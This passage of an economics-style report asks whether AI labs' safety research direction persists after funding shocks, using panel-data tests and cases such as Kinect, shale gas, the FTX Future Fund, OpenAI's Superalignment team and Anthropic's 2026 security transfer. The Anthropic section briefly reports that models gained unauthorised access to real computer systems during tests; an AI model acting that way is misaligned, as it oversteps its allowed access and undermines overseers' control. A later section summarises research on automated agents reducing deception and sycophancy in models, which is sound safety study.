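Even the best of these estimators can mistake a research head's fading enthusiasm for feedback, because both can produce the same record. Knowing why Lab C's safety share rose might separate the two explanations. If an outside donor paid for the extra work and then stopped, the head's enthusiasm didn't cause the rise. Any extra safety work after the money ran out must then be a lasting effect of the funding.

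### How the test works

Econometricians associate this test with Chamberlain. Let x(t) be a lab's outside conditions in year t, such as the safety grants it holds, and let c be its lasting preference. If only preference and present conditions matter, then:

D(flow(t) | x(1), …, x(T), c) = D(flow(t) | x(t), c)

D stands for the distribution of the lab's output, given the variables after the bar. The equation means that once we know a lab's preference and this year's grants, its grants from other years don't help predict this year's output. Imbens and Wooldridge (2008) give the condition in this form and credit Chamberlain with its name, strict exogeneity conditional on the unobserved effect. If grants that ended three years ago still help predict output, the past is affecting current output in some way, and past research is the obvious candidate.

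Heckman compares the whole problem to an older one in econometrics, the difficulty of telling an effect that takes several years to play out from random disturbances that last several years. Chamberlain's *Panel Data* has a section on choosing between the two. *Testing for Choice Dynamics in Panel Data* (Erdem and Sun, 2001) applies his method to shoppers' choices of brand, using past values of outside variables and leaving out past purchases. For example, if last month's discount on a brand still predicts who buys it given this month's prices, buying it once probably made people more likely to buy it again.

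A two-stage version also gives the size of the feedback. Z(i) measures how much of the shock reached lab i, and the constants are those for labs and years:

Stage 1: log K(i, t − 1) = constants + p × Z(i)

Stage 2: log flow(i, t) = constants + e × (the log stock predicted by stage 1)

Stage 1 estimates the part of the safety stock that the shock produced, and stage 2 tests whether that part raises later output. With a single shock and two groups, one with a grant and one without, the estimate is the gain in output divided by the gain in stock. For Lab A, this is about 6 percent divided by 20 percent, which recovers the elasticity of 0.3 assumed earlier. For Lab B, the estimate is zero, however strong its founders' preference.

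In the car study, past fuel prices could have served as Z. As before, testing for path dependence also requires running stage 2 a second time, with capability papers as the outcome.

### Three conditions

The shock must end before the researcher starts to measure its effect. Publication delays can violate this condition even when the money stops on time. Suppose Lab B publishes seven of its ten grant papers in the grant year and the other three a year later. Its stock rises from 50 to 57, and its flow the next year is 13 instead of 10. The two-stage calculation then gives an elasticity of about 2, although Lab B has no feedback.

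Waiting until the last grant paper is out solves this, but real effects can fade if the wait is too long. *Heterogeneity and Dynamic Dependence in Panel Analysis of Individual Behavior* (2022) used Australian data from 2002 to 2009 to trace how a health shock affects labour market participation, and found that the shock by itself has only temporary effects. A lab's response to a grant might likewise last three years and be missed by a test that looks after ten.

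The second condition is that the shock did not change the lab's preferences directly. Suppose an accident leads a lab to bring in extra safety staff for six months and also frightens its managers. If the lab does more safety work two years later, the fright may be the reason. (A preference that grew out of the staff's work would count as feedback.) One check is to look at kinds of safety work that the temporary staff did not do. Frightened managers would probably expand those too, while a new set of tests built by the staff would mainly help projects that can use it.

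Finally, the shock must leave no lasting asset apart from the research and what people learned by doing it. A grant that buys computer chips makes safety work cheaper for as long as the chips run, even if every funded project fails. Any later work that results from this lower cost isn't feedback from the earlier research. Grants that paid only for salaries would give a cleaner test.

### The Kinect sensor

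In November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox game console. A week later a Spanish student released free software that let other machines read the sensor's data. Researchers who study motion had been using cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000 and writing much of their own code to track movement. Kinect cost $150 and did much of the tracking itself. Neither the researchers nor Microsoft had expected Kinect to become a research tool, so researchers' plans to change topic can't have caused the change.

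In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) compared papers from the four years before the launch with those from the four years after. They followed 12,549 established researchers, who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and 9,590 newcomers, who first did so afterward. They matched both groups with other computer scientists and engineers whose output, number of co-authors and range of topics had been similar before the launch. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in each group with the change among its matches over the same years. To measure research direction, they used software that sorts abstracts into about 50 topics a year by the words they contain.

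| Change relative to matched researchers | Established | Newcomers | Newcomers, without motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Topics covered per year | +8% | +65% | +36% |
| New topics, weighted by distance from old ones | +7% | +66% | +22% |

The middle column probably overstates the effect. People count as newcomers only if they published on motion sensing after the launch, so they take up a new topic by definition. Researchers in a productive period are also more likely to qualify. Leaving out the motion-sensing papers fixes only the first problem. The figures for established researchers have neither problem, because these people qualified through their work before the launch.

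The differences appeared in 2011 and were still there in 2014, but this doesn't show feedback, because the shock had not ended by then. Kinect was still on sale, and Microsoft had released a second version in 2013. Researchers who still worked on motion in 2014 may have been building on their work from 2011, or they may just have liked having a cheap sensor. Microsoft stopped production in 2017, so a longer panel could cover the years after that, but the sensors already in laboratories kept working, which violates the condition about lasting assets.

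The study does count against strong lock-in among these researchers. The established researchers who had specialised most in motion sensing broadened their topics most after the launch, so extensive past work on one subject did not keep them from taking up others. The newcomers' results also suggest that a cheap shared tool can draw in people new to a field. A free test for deceptive behaviour might likewise draw people into safety research, however much of it their lab had done before.

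### The shale gas boom

New drilling methods raised American natural gas production by half between 2007 and 2018, mostly from shale. Cheaper gas makes fossil-fuel electricity cheaper, which lowers the reward for inventing better solar panels or wind turbines. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) found that renewable energy fell from 1.9 percent of American patent applications in 2009 to 0.8 percent in 2016. American inventors' yearly filings of green patents, which include nuclear energy and biofuels, fell from 2,955 to 860 over the same period. Renewable patents also fell relative to fossil-fuel patents in Canada, France and Germany, although France and Germany don't produce shale gas.

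To test whether gas prices were responsible, Acemoglu and colleagues ran a regression on data from 32 countries between 1978 and 2016, with country and year fixed effects. When gas prices were 1 percent higher, the ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents was about 0.2 to 0.25 percent higher two years later. They describe this as a correlation.

At that elasticity, even halving gas prices would lower the ratio by only about 16 percent, but the renewable share of American patents fell by more than half. The year constants remove any response that all countries shared, so the full effect of gas prices could be larger. But Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that inventors may have been running out of easy ideas in green technology. They doubt that Chinese solar panels were the main cause in the United States, because American patents for wind power fell too.

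Path dependence comes from the theoretical model, in which scientists favour the technology with the larger market, as in the 2012 model of clean and dirty energy. A gas boom moves some scientists to fossil fuels, which improves fossil-fuel technology and attracts more scientists the next year. If green technology starts strong enough, the economy still becomes clean, but later. If it starts in a middle range, the boom pushes the economy into a "fossil-fuel trap", in which all research eventually goes to fossil fuels. When Acemoglu and colleagues fit the model to American electricity, the country falls into the trap under the policies of 2006 to 2020, but escapes after a long delay if the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy support is permanent.

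The model assumes feedback, so these results show what feedback could do but are not evidence that it exists. They also don't show what happens after a shock ends, because gas extraction becomes permanently more productive in the model and the patent data stop in 2016, while the boom was still under way.

The country panel could still support Chamberlain's test, because national gas prices have fallen as well as risen. Someone could add prices from six or eight years earlier to the regression, alongside recent prices. If an old price rise still went with more green patents after prices had come back down, that would be evidence of feedback. But some energy research takes many years, so part of the effect could be a delayed response to the original price rise.

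### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Shocks that clearly ended, such as wartime research funding, are rare, and AI safety has had few shocks of any kind. The break-up of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024 changed staff and priorities at the same time, so it is hard to use as a test. The Future Fund is more promising. It gave grants for AI safety and other causes with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

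The collapse cut funding suddenly but permanently, since the Future Fund never came back. The grants it had already paid make a better test, because they raised funding temporarily and the reason they weren't renewed had nothing to do with anyone's safety research.

The treated group would be safety researchers whose grants the Future Fund had paid in full before the collapse. The comparison group would be those whose grants it had approved but not paid. If the grants covered a year or two of work, the treated group would have spent the money by 2025, but would have had more chance to build a stock of safety research. The main outcome would be the number of safety papers each group published from 2025 onward. Counting their other papers as well would show whether the groups differed in research direction or only in how much they published.

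Totals for the whole field can't replace this comparison. Safety papers at the three main conferences roughly doubled between 2022 and 2023 despite the collapse. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the attention it attracted would hide the effect of losing one funder.

The most likely flaw is that the broken promise itself harmed the unpaid group. Someone who had left a job or hired an assistant because of an approved grant may have had to give up safety research when the money didn't arrive. The test would then overstate feedback, because part of the gap between the groups would come from this harm rather than from the paid group's research. Applicants whom the Future Fund had narrowly rejected would be a useful third group, since they received neither money nor a promise.

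If other donors replaced most of the missing grants, both groups would have built similar stocks of research, and stage 1 would show almost no difference between them. Researchers who received their grants may also have left some of the money unspent in case FTX's creditors reclaimed it, which would shrink the difference further.

The sample could also easily be too small. With Lab A's figures, the grants would raise the recipients' later output by only about 6 percent. Even if chance were the only source of noise in the counts, each group would have to publish more than 2,000 papers for that difference to reach twice its standard error. For beginners whose grant doubled their stock, the same elasticity implies a difference of about 23 percent, and about 170 papers in the comparison group would be enough. A study should therefore focus on people who were new to safety research in 2022.

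Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would require records of which grants the Future Fund had actually paid.

### Anthropic's transfer of engineers

In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that researchers moved to safeguards and security from pretraining, the first large stage of training a model, and from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic described the effort in August, after reporting that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, but the effort began before those reports.

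The transfer may have been close to an outside shock for an individual engineer, but Anthropic chose it because its security team believed that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Researchers can therefore use the transfer to test whether a few months of security work changes what people do afterward, but not whether it changes the company's direction.

The test would compare the treated group, the engineers who moved, with product engineers of similar skill and seniority who stayed. The outcome would be the share of working time each group spends on security and safeguards in 2027. Company records could show this, but almost none of it would appear in publications.

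The researchers should be compared separately because their moves are better evidence of a change in research direction. Someone who leaves pretraining for safeguards has moved from capability work to safety work, while someone who secures servers may not be doing safety research. For the researchers, a better outcome to measure would be the number of safety and capability projects they later join.

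Selection bias is the most likely flaw. Anthropic probably chose people whose skills suited the task, and such people are more likely to do security work later whether or not they took part. Matching people on what they worked on before April would reduce the problem. Comparing long assignments with short ones would not help, because teams with the worst problems presumably took longest to meet the criteria.

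The transfer ended for most teams, but the pressure that led to it continued. After the reports in July, the company paused some evaluations and training environments, and in August it announced that it was redoubling its work on cyber defence. An engineer who does more security work in 2027 may be responding to this later push rather than to the transfer.

The first push also left systems that need upkeep, such as computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default. In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models, for about a month while it rebuilt the system that checks those environments. The people who maintain these systems would appear to have changed direction even if they had learned nothing from the months of security work.

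Only a large effect would show up in a group of this size. If 10 percent of the engineers who stayed took up security work in 2027, about 18 percent of the 150 who moved would have to do so for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Anthropic's account gives no figures on what the engineers did after they returned, and by October 2026 most had been back for only a few months.

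## Whether direction belongs to the lab or to its researchers

The engineers who moved to security at Anthropic may continue that work at another company. People who leave a lab take their skills and interests with them but leave its test suites and data behind. Some of what looks like a lab's safety stock may therefore belong to its researchers.

Suppose a grant has raised Lab A's stock from 50 to 60, so that with an elasticity of 0.3 it would publish 10.6 safety papers the next year instead of ten. The researchers who wrote the extra papers then join a rival with a stock of 50 and the same elasticity, and Lab A replaces them with newcomers. If the grant's only lasting effect was to make those researchers more skilled, Lab A goes back to ten papers and the rival rises to 10.6. If its only lasting effect was to give Lab A tools that the lab owns, Lab A still publishes 10.6 and the rival stays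 at ten. The field gets 20.6 papers either way. A funder who cares about the field's total can ignore the difference, but a few resignations could undo a grant meant to change one lab.

Resignations also distort an estimate from a panel of labs. Lab A's old papers still count toward its stock after the researchers who wrote them leave, so its output falls while its measured stock stays high. The regression would then underestimate the feedback, because that past work still leads to new research, but at the rival lab.

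### Following researchers who change employer

Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis published a method in 1999 for telling high-wage workers from high-wage firms, using people who change jobs. The same *mover design* could divide research direction between people and labs:

safety share(i, t) = person(i) + lab(j) + year(t) + error(i, t)

Here i is a researcher, j is the lab where i works in year t, and each person and each lab has a constant. Four imaginary researchers show how it works:

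| Researcher | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lab F, 70% safety | Lab E, 50% |
| Ben | Lab E, 10% | Lab F, 30% |
| Cara | Lab F, 80% | Lab F, 80% |
| Dan | Lab E, 20% | Lab E, 20% |

In year 1 the average share is 75 percent at Lab F and 15 percent at Lab E, a gap of 60 points. Ana's share drops by 20 points when she leaves Lab F, and Ben's rises by 20 when he arrives there. Working at Lab F therefore accounts for 20 points of the gap, and differences between the two labs' researchers account for the other 40. Cara's and Dan's records can't separate these two effects, because Cara's record would be the same if she were more safety-minded and her lab less so. Two labs can be compared only if people move between them, directly or through other labs.

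The design assumes that a researcher's move is unrelated to anything else that changes their share. A fixed taste for safety doesn't bias the estimate, even if it determines where someone works, because the person's own constant absorbs it, but a change in that taste can. Suppose neither lab has any effect, but Ben becomes worried about AI at the end of year 1, decides to spend 30 percent of his time on safety, and joins Lab F because he likes its mission. Ana loses interest in safety at the same time and leaves for Lab E to build products. The table would be the same, and the regression would still attribute 20 points to Lab F.

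Moves motivated by mission are often of this kind. A common check is whether moves in opposite directions produce equal and opposite changes, but Ana and Ben would pass it. Looking at several years of their earlier work would reveal a gradual change of interest, but not a sudden one followed by a quick resignation. Moves caused by an office closing or a visa running out are better evidence, although even then people usually choose where to go next.

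The person and lab constants also say nothing about feedback, since either could be a lasting preference. For that, the equation needs two stocks:

safety papers(i, t) = person(i) × lab(j) × year(t) × P(i, t − 1)^u × K(j, t − 1)^v

P is the researcher's own safety stock, and K is the stock that the lab's other researchers have built up there. A researcher who changes labs keeps P but gets a new K, so u measures the feedback that researchers carry with them and v measures the feedback that stays in the lab. Estimating both would take long records for many researchers who have changed labs, since short records would cause the same errors for individuals as they do for labs.

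Studies have used inventors' moves between firms to explain how much they invent. Bhaskarabhatla, Hegde and Peeters (2016), in *How Much Do Individuals and Organizations Contribute to Innovation?*, found that fixed effects for individual inventors explain between a quarter and a third of the variation in American patent holders' output, while fixed effects for firms explain 4 to 15 percent. Cabral, Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues (2020), in *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?*, used 37 years of data and estimated that inventors' human capital is five to ten times as important as firms' capabilities.

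These results make it plausible that a lab would lose much of its ability to do safety research if its staff left. But like the studies of whether firms keep innovating, they measure output, not direction, so they don't show who decides what the staff work on.

### What it costs to change topic

Evidence from other fields indicates that changing topic is hard for researchers. If it were easy, their past work would not tie them to a topic, and a lab could redirect its existing staff.

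*The pivot penalty in research*, published by Hill, Yin and colleagues in Nature in 2025, measures how far papers and patents depart from their authors' earlier work. For papers, it compares the journals each one cites with the journals its authors had cited before. Among the papers closest to their authors' previous work, 7.4 percent reached the top 5 percent of their field by citations, compared with 2.2 percent of the most distant papers. The penalty also appeared when an outside event such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers into a new subject, so it doesn't arise only because researchers switch subjects when their work is going badly.

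*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) also measures the cost of changing direction, as the amount of money it takes for a scientist to accept a change. It uses calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that set aside money for narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children. Each call gave thousands of scientists a choice between more money and staying close to their own work. The main comparison covers about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in roughly one in 1,800 of them.

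Scientists' decisions to apply for funding depended far more on a所 call's similarity to their past work than on the amount offered. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to a call affected applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimates that a scientist would need about four times the expected NIH funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from earlier work. He gives the example of someone who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, for whom one standard deviation is roughly the step from a dengue vaccine to a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. Moving from training large models to studying deception in them seems at least as big a step, though nobody has measured both on the same scale.

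*Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) examines who produces the extra clean patents when incentives change. Its data cover about 873,000 inventors who work on electricity generation. In an average year, 30 percent of active inventors had patented only in clean energy within the previous three years, 60 percent only in fossil fuels or in grey technologies such as more efficient combustion, and 10 percent in both. Because of the three-year window, an inventor who switched five years earlier counts as a specialist.

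When natural gas is 10 percent more expensive, an inventor already active in clean energy files about 5 percent more clean patents. From this and similar estimates for newcomers, Dugoua and Gerarden predicted what a lasting price rise of 54 percent would do over ten years. Clean patenting would increase by 26 percent, and the extra patents would come from these groups:

| Source of the extra clean patents | Share |
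|---|---|
| Inventors already working on clean energy | 71% |
| People new to patenting | 23% |
| Inventors from grey or fossil-fuel technology | 6.5% |
| Inventors from outside energy | −1% (not distinguishable from zero) |

Newcomers contribute more in ordinary times. People who had never patented before produced about a third of all clean patents in the data, while those who had worked only on grey or fossil-fuel technology produced 4 percent. So higher prices mostly led clean specialists to produce more, and few people switched to clean technology.

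If AI researchers behave the same way, extra money for safety would at first go mainly to people who already do safety work, and only a few researchers would move over from capability teams. A lab that had lost its safety specialists would then increase its safety work only a little, even with a generous budget. But Dugoua and Gerarden assume that gas prices affect inventors through the firms they patent with. The specialists may therefore have responded because their employers gave them more resources, and Dugoua and Gerarden can't distinguish this from the specialists' own choices.

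### A cost of switching or a taste for the old topic

If past work has made it harder for a researcher to switch topics, that difficulty is a form of feedback. But a researcher who is reluctant to switch simply because they have always preferred the old topic is showing a lasting preference.

The fourfold figure includes resistance to change from both the lab and its researchers. Myers lists equipment, which often costs more than $100,000 apiece in biomedicine, along with the limits of specialised knowledge and scientists' preferences about the nature of their work. Because his estimate combines these factors, he calls it a behavioural parameter, which measures how strongly scientists resist a change without identifying why.

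Whether researchers stay with a new topic after the money for switching ends should help to show if effort or taste had held them back. Those held back only by the effort of switching now know the new topic and have a reason to stay, while those held back by taste return to their old one. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary of Myers's results, compares winners of the targeted grants with applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had a lower chance of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners' papers moved toward the topic of the call, but the change faded after four to five years. Many NIH grants last about that long, so the redirection seems to have ended roughly when the money did.

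This suggests that taste explains the pattern, but accumulated expertise could produce the same result. After four years on a new topic, a scientist with twenty years of earlier work still has most of their expertise in the old one and may find it easier to return. Younger researchers have less earlier work to return to, so if expertise explains the pattern, they should stay with the new topic more often. If taste explains it, age should matter less.

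People face some of the penalty for switching fields even before they have done much research. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found it among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have not yet built the expertise and reputation that an established scientist loses by switching. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field, although this evidence is only suggestive. Here the obstacle is partly how other people judge an outsider. A safety team that hires only people with safety papers would create the same obstacle for a capability engineer who wanted to switch, even if that engineer could easily learn the work.

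### The founding of Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. It said that he and several colleagues planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. That project became Anthropic, which announced itself in May 2021 with $124 million in funding. The founders included Daniela Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of safety and policy, and Chris Olah, who had led its interpretability work.

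Interpretability research seems to have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic with the researchers who did it. In 2020 Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, which traced small circuits inside networks that recognise images. In December 2021 his group at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which did something similar for language models. OpenAI released one more prominent interpretability paper in early 2021, which Olah co-wrote, but its next one appears to date from May 2023.

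Training from human feedback, by contrast, continued at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Dario Amodei had helped develop it at OpenAI, and Anthropic published its own version in 2022, the same year OpenAI published its paper on models that follow instructions. Jan Leike, who had worked on the method at DeepMind, had joined OpenAI in early 2021 and led its alignment research. OpenAI also had a commercial use for the method, but not for circuits.

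The contrast is consistent with researchers taking the interpretability stock with them when they left, while the lab kept or quickly replaced the stock for human feedback. But the founders left because of the direction they wanted. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own vision. They might therefore have done more safety work in 2021 wherever they were, as Ben did in the example.

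The mover design has a further problem with new labs such as Anthropic, where nearly everyone who set the initial direction came from OpenAI at about the same time. Anthropic's lab constant would then be the average change in the founders' work after they left OpenAI, which includes the effect of their new control over the budget as well as any change in what they wanted. Later recruits who came from elsewhere for ordinary reasons would be more informative. The OpenAI side of the comparison is also confounded, because OpenAI lost staff and gained a successful product within two years.

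### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team's first aim was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power. In December the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one.

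Both leaders left in May 2024, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and was spreading its remaining members across other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that he had for some time disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share.

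Leike joined Anthropic the same month and continued his agenda there, saying that his new team would work on supervising stronger systems, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which has published very little, so a study that relied on papers couldn't show how his direction changed after he moved.

OpenAI continued to publish safety research. In June 2024 it released a paper on finding features in GPT-4, but Leike and Sutskever were among its authors, so the work predated the closure. Later papers are better evidence. Two researchers who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper still do safety work. Bowen Baker stayed at OpenAI and led work published in 2025 on reading models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Jan Hendrik Kirchner moved to Anthropic and in 2026 co-wrote a study of automated alignment researchers.

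Such a comparison would miss people who left research altogether or now work on unpublished products, so it doesn't establish that direction belongs to researchers. The closure also isn't a measure of how much safety work OpenAI lost. The disagreement over priorities could have both reduced the company's safety research and driven Leike out, in which case his departure didn't cause the reduction. A more useful study would list everyone on the team in April 2024 and follow each person's work through 2026, with members of OpenAI's other research teams as a comparison. It would need company project records to cover work that papers leave out.

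### When AI systems do the research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) bears on what happens to these costs if software replaces some of the specialists. In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Four agents first surveyed the literature on one failure. Five others then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying each for about half an hour on a single chip, and sharing the scores.

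For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

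For path dependence, it matters more that the same system worked on all ten problems. A person who moved from privacy to deception research would need to learn a new literature, which the agents did at the start of each run. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the literature survey and the training runs.

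If research generally came to work like this, the feedback that people carry would matter much less. In the equation with two stocks, P would nearly disappear, since an agent can read what earlier agents wrote and any lab can buy the same agent. Each year's direction would depend mainly on what managers asked for, so labs would be more like Lab B, whose output follows the founders' budget. A grant that trained five safety researchers would have less lasting effect if five agents could do the same work. But the study moved agents only from one safety problem to another. The same ease of switching would presumably let a lab move its agents from safety to capability work very quickly.

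Others could reply that a lab's tools would then do more than its people did to keep it on its existing research direction. The agents had three to five tests to improve on for each failure, plus a hidden one to check the result, and Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have nothing to work toward when a new failure has no tests. Someone has to build those tests, and a lab with a long record of safety work will have more of them. In a single trial, removing the literature survey cut the agents' gains from 29.4 to 20.7 percent of the possible improvement. The agents also followed that literature closely, with 98 percent of their methods against excessive agreement with users building on the same 2023 technique.

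Much of this material is public, however, so it creates path dependence in the field more than in any one lab. The private part includes unreleased models. In a second experiment, agents spent about 60 hours on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its safety score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Outsiders would have needed Anthropic's permission to do this, whatever agents they had.

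Computing budgets could also keep a lab working in the same research direction. A team can run a half-hour experiment on one chip without having to justify the expense. But Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when systems work for days at a time, and experiments that long would compete with capability research for the same machines. A team that already had an allocation would then have an advantage over one that had to ask for it. However, the Superalignment team was publicly promised computing power and, by Leike's account, still struggled to get enough, so a budget keeps a lab on the same research only as long as its managers want it to.

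Human specialists would also remain necessary wherever no test can settle whether the work is right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes important tasks like this, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. If so, switching would become easy only for problems with good tests. For the rest, a lab would still depend on people who had spent years on the subject.

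Labs could measure this now by recording the time and money they spend between deciding to start a new topic and getting the first useful result. They could record what they spend on building tests separately, and compare topics close to their past work with distant ones. If agents remove the extra time and money needed to switch topics, the difference between near and distant topics should shrink once the tests exist.

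## How long an early funding push lasts

If people and labs find it hard to change topics, some effect of a temporary push should remain after the money runs out. The size of that remaining effect depends on the stock elasticity e and the depreciation rate d. The next three subsections calculate what the car estimates would imply for AI labs if the same elasticities applied there, which nobody has established.

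### From an elasticity to a half-life

Take a lab whose output is steady. With depreciation at 20 percent, four-fifths of its stock at the end of each year is left over from the year before and one-fifth is new. Suppose a grant has made the stock 1 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. A year later the left-over part is still 1 percent larger, but the new part is only e percent larger. With e at 0.3, the whole stock is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 percent larger. In general, the effect on the stock shrinks each year to this fraction of what it was:

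1 − d(1 − e)

The papers that follow from the grant can be added up in the same way. One extra paper makes the stock larger by one paper. In a steady lab, a stock that is one paper larger produces d × e extra papers the next year, or 0.06 if e is 0.3. The year after it produces 0.86 times as many, and so on. The whole series adds up to:

further papers per extra paper = e/(1 − e)

The depreciation rate has dropped out of this total. When research becomes outdated faster, each year's contribution is larger but the contributions end sooner.

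The table applies both formulas with d set to 20 percent. The three middle rows use the elasticities for clean patents that Aghion and colleagues estimated using different methods to control for lasting differences between firms.

| Stock elasticity | Effect on stock left after one year | Half-life | Further papers per extra paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lasting preference only) | 80% | 3.1 years | 0 |
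| 0.293 (control function) | 85.9% | 4.5 years | 0.4 |
| 0.426 (Hausman, Hall and Griliches) | 88.5% | 5.7 years | 0.7 |
| 0.883 (pre-sample mean) | 97.7% | 29 years | 7.5 |
| 1 (lock-in) | 100% | never fades | no limit |

A donor who pays for ten extra safety papers would therefore get about four more under the lowest of the car estimates and about 75 more under the highest. The highest probably includes some lasting preference, so the lower two are better guides.

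The half-life alone can be misleading. Even without feedback, the stock takes 3.1 years to lose half of the push, which is most of the 4.5 years in the second row. The last column is more useful to a funder who wants to know what a grant leads to.

When the elasticity is close to 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the predicted number of further papers. The estimate of 0.293 has a standard error of 0.025, and moving two standard errors either way gives about 0.3 to 0.5 further papers. The estimate of 0.883 has a standard error of 0.032, and the same calculation gives 4.5 to 18. An elasticity above 1 would make the effect of a one-year grant grow forever, even in a field that was otherwise not growing, which is another reason to doubt that the coefficient of 1.034 in the later car study measures feedback alone.

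Faster depreciation shortens the effect. If safety research lost 40 percent of its value a year, the effect's half-life with an elasticity of 0.293 would fall from 4.5 years to 2.1. The total would still be 0.4 further papers, but most of that output would appear within two or three years of the grant.

These figures assume that the lab isn't growing, that it and other labs don't learn from each other, and that safety and capability stocks don't affect each other's output. The last assumption makes little difference to the clean figures, because a larger clean stock had almost no effect on dirty patents. But dirty research depended more on its own past than clean research did. With the dirty elasticity of 0.557, a push would have a half-life of 7.5 years and lead to 1.3 further patents for each extra one. If capability work resembled dirty research in this way, the effects of a temporary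 boom in capability funding would last longer than those of an equally large boom in safety funding.

The formulas also assume a small push. Suppose a grant doubles a lab's safety stock from 50 to 100, and the elasticity is 0.3. The formula predicts 21 further papers, but a year-by-year calculation gives about 17, because each addition to the stock leads to slightly fewer new papers as the stock grows. The formulas are likely to overestimate the effect of early grants in this way, because stocks are still small when the grants are made.

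### Growth in the field

Safety research has been anything but steady. The number of safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences roughly doubled each year, on average, between 2019 and 2026. Let g be the yearly growth rate of both flow and stock. In a growing field, new papers make up a larger part of the stock and older ones a smaller part, so the effect of a push relative to the trend shrinks each year to this fraction:

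[(g + d)e + 1 − d]/(1 + g)

With no growth, this becomes the earlier formula. If the field doubles every year and e is 0.3, the fraction is 0.58 instead of 0.86, and the half-life is about 15 months.

The number of extra papers can grow all the same. Suppose a donor pays for ten extra papers when the field's stock is 500.

| Year | Stock without the grant | Extra stock | Extra stock in percent | Extra papers that year |
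|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (grant) | 500 | 10 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 11.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 15.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The stock would have been 1.2 percent larger in year 2 and only 0.4 percent larger by year 4. But the extra stock would have grown from 12 to 16, because the total stock grew from 1,000 to 4,000. The extra stock keeps growing as long as e is greater than d/(g + d). With the car study's baseline elasticity of 0.306, the field must grow by more than about 45 percent a year for this to hold. If growth then slowed to 30 percent, the extra stock would start to shrink by about 5 percent a year. Without feedback, it shrinks by 20 percent a year however fast the field grows.

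The percentage is the better measure for a funder who wants to change research direction, since capability work is growing too. The absolute number is more relevant if a particular problem needs a certain amount of research before anyone can solve it.

The growing absolute effect is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that a field with 1 percent more past work attracts 0.3 percent more new work, even when the new work comes from people with no connection to the old. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to an established safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text was available did. Most of the recent growth has therefore come from outside the groups that early donors supported. The newcomers may have started because they read the early work or because chat models became popular, and in the second case the early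 grants contributed little to their work.

### Work that other labs can use

A push to a whole industry lasts longer than a push to one firm, because each firm also builds on the others' patent stocks. With the car study's combined elasticity for clean patents (0.306 + 0.268 = 0.574), the same formulas give a half-life of about 8 years, and each extra patent leads to about 1.35 more.

The total would be the same if only one firm received the money, provided that firms are of similar size and learn equally from each other. In an industry with many firms, about a third of the further patents would come from the funded firm and two-thirds from the others, so a funder who tracked only the funded firm would miss most of the effect.

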